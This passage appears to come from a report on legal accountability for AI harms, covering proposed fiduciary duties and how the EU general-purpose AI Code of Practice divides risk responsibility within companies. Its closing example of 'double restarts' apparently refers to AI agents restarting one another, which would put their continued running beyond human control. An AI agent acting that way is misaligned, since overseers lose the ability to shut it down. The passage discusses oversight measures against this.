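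Custers and colleagues concede that overlapping duties do not fully solve this when the technology makes most of the decisions. They suggest adding fiduciary duties, the strict duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, so that courts would look for whoever took too little care instead of whoever was nearest. These duties come from common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, and Custers and colleagues doubt they would transfer easily to much of Europe.

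The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a more practical approach by dividing responsibility within the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), model providers that follow the code must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this management works. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a company made an engineer responsible for double restarts, that engineer would then need access to both agents' logs and the power to stop a restart.
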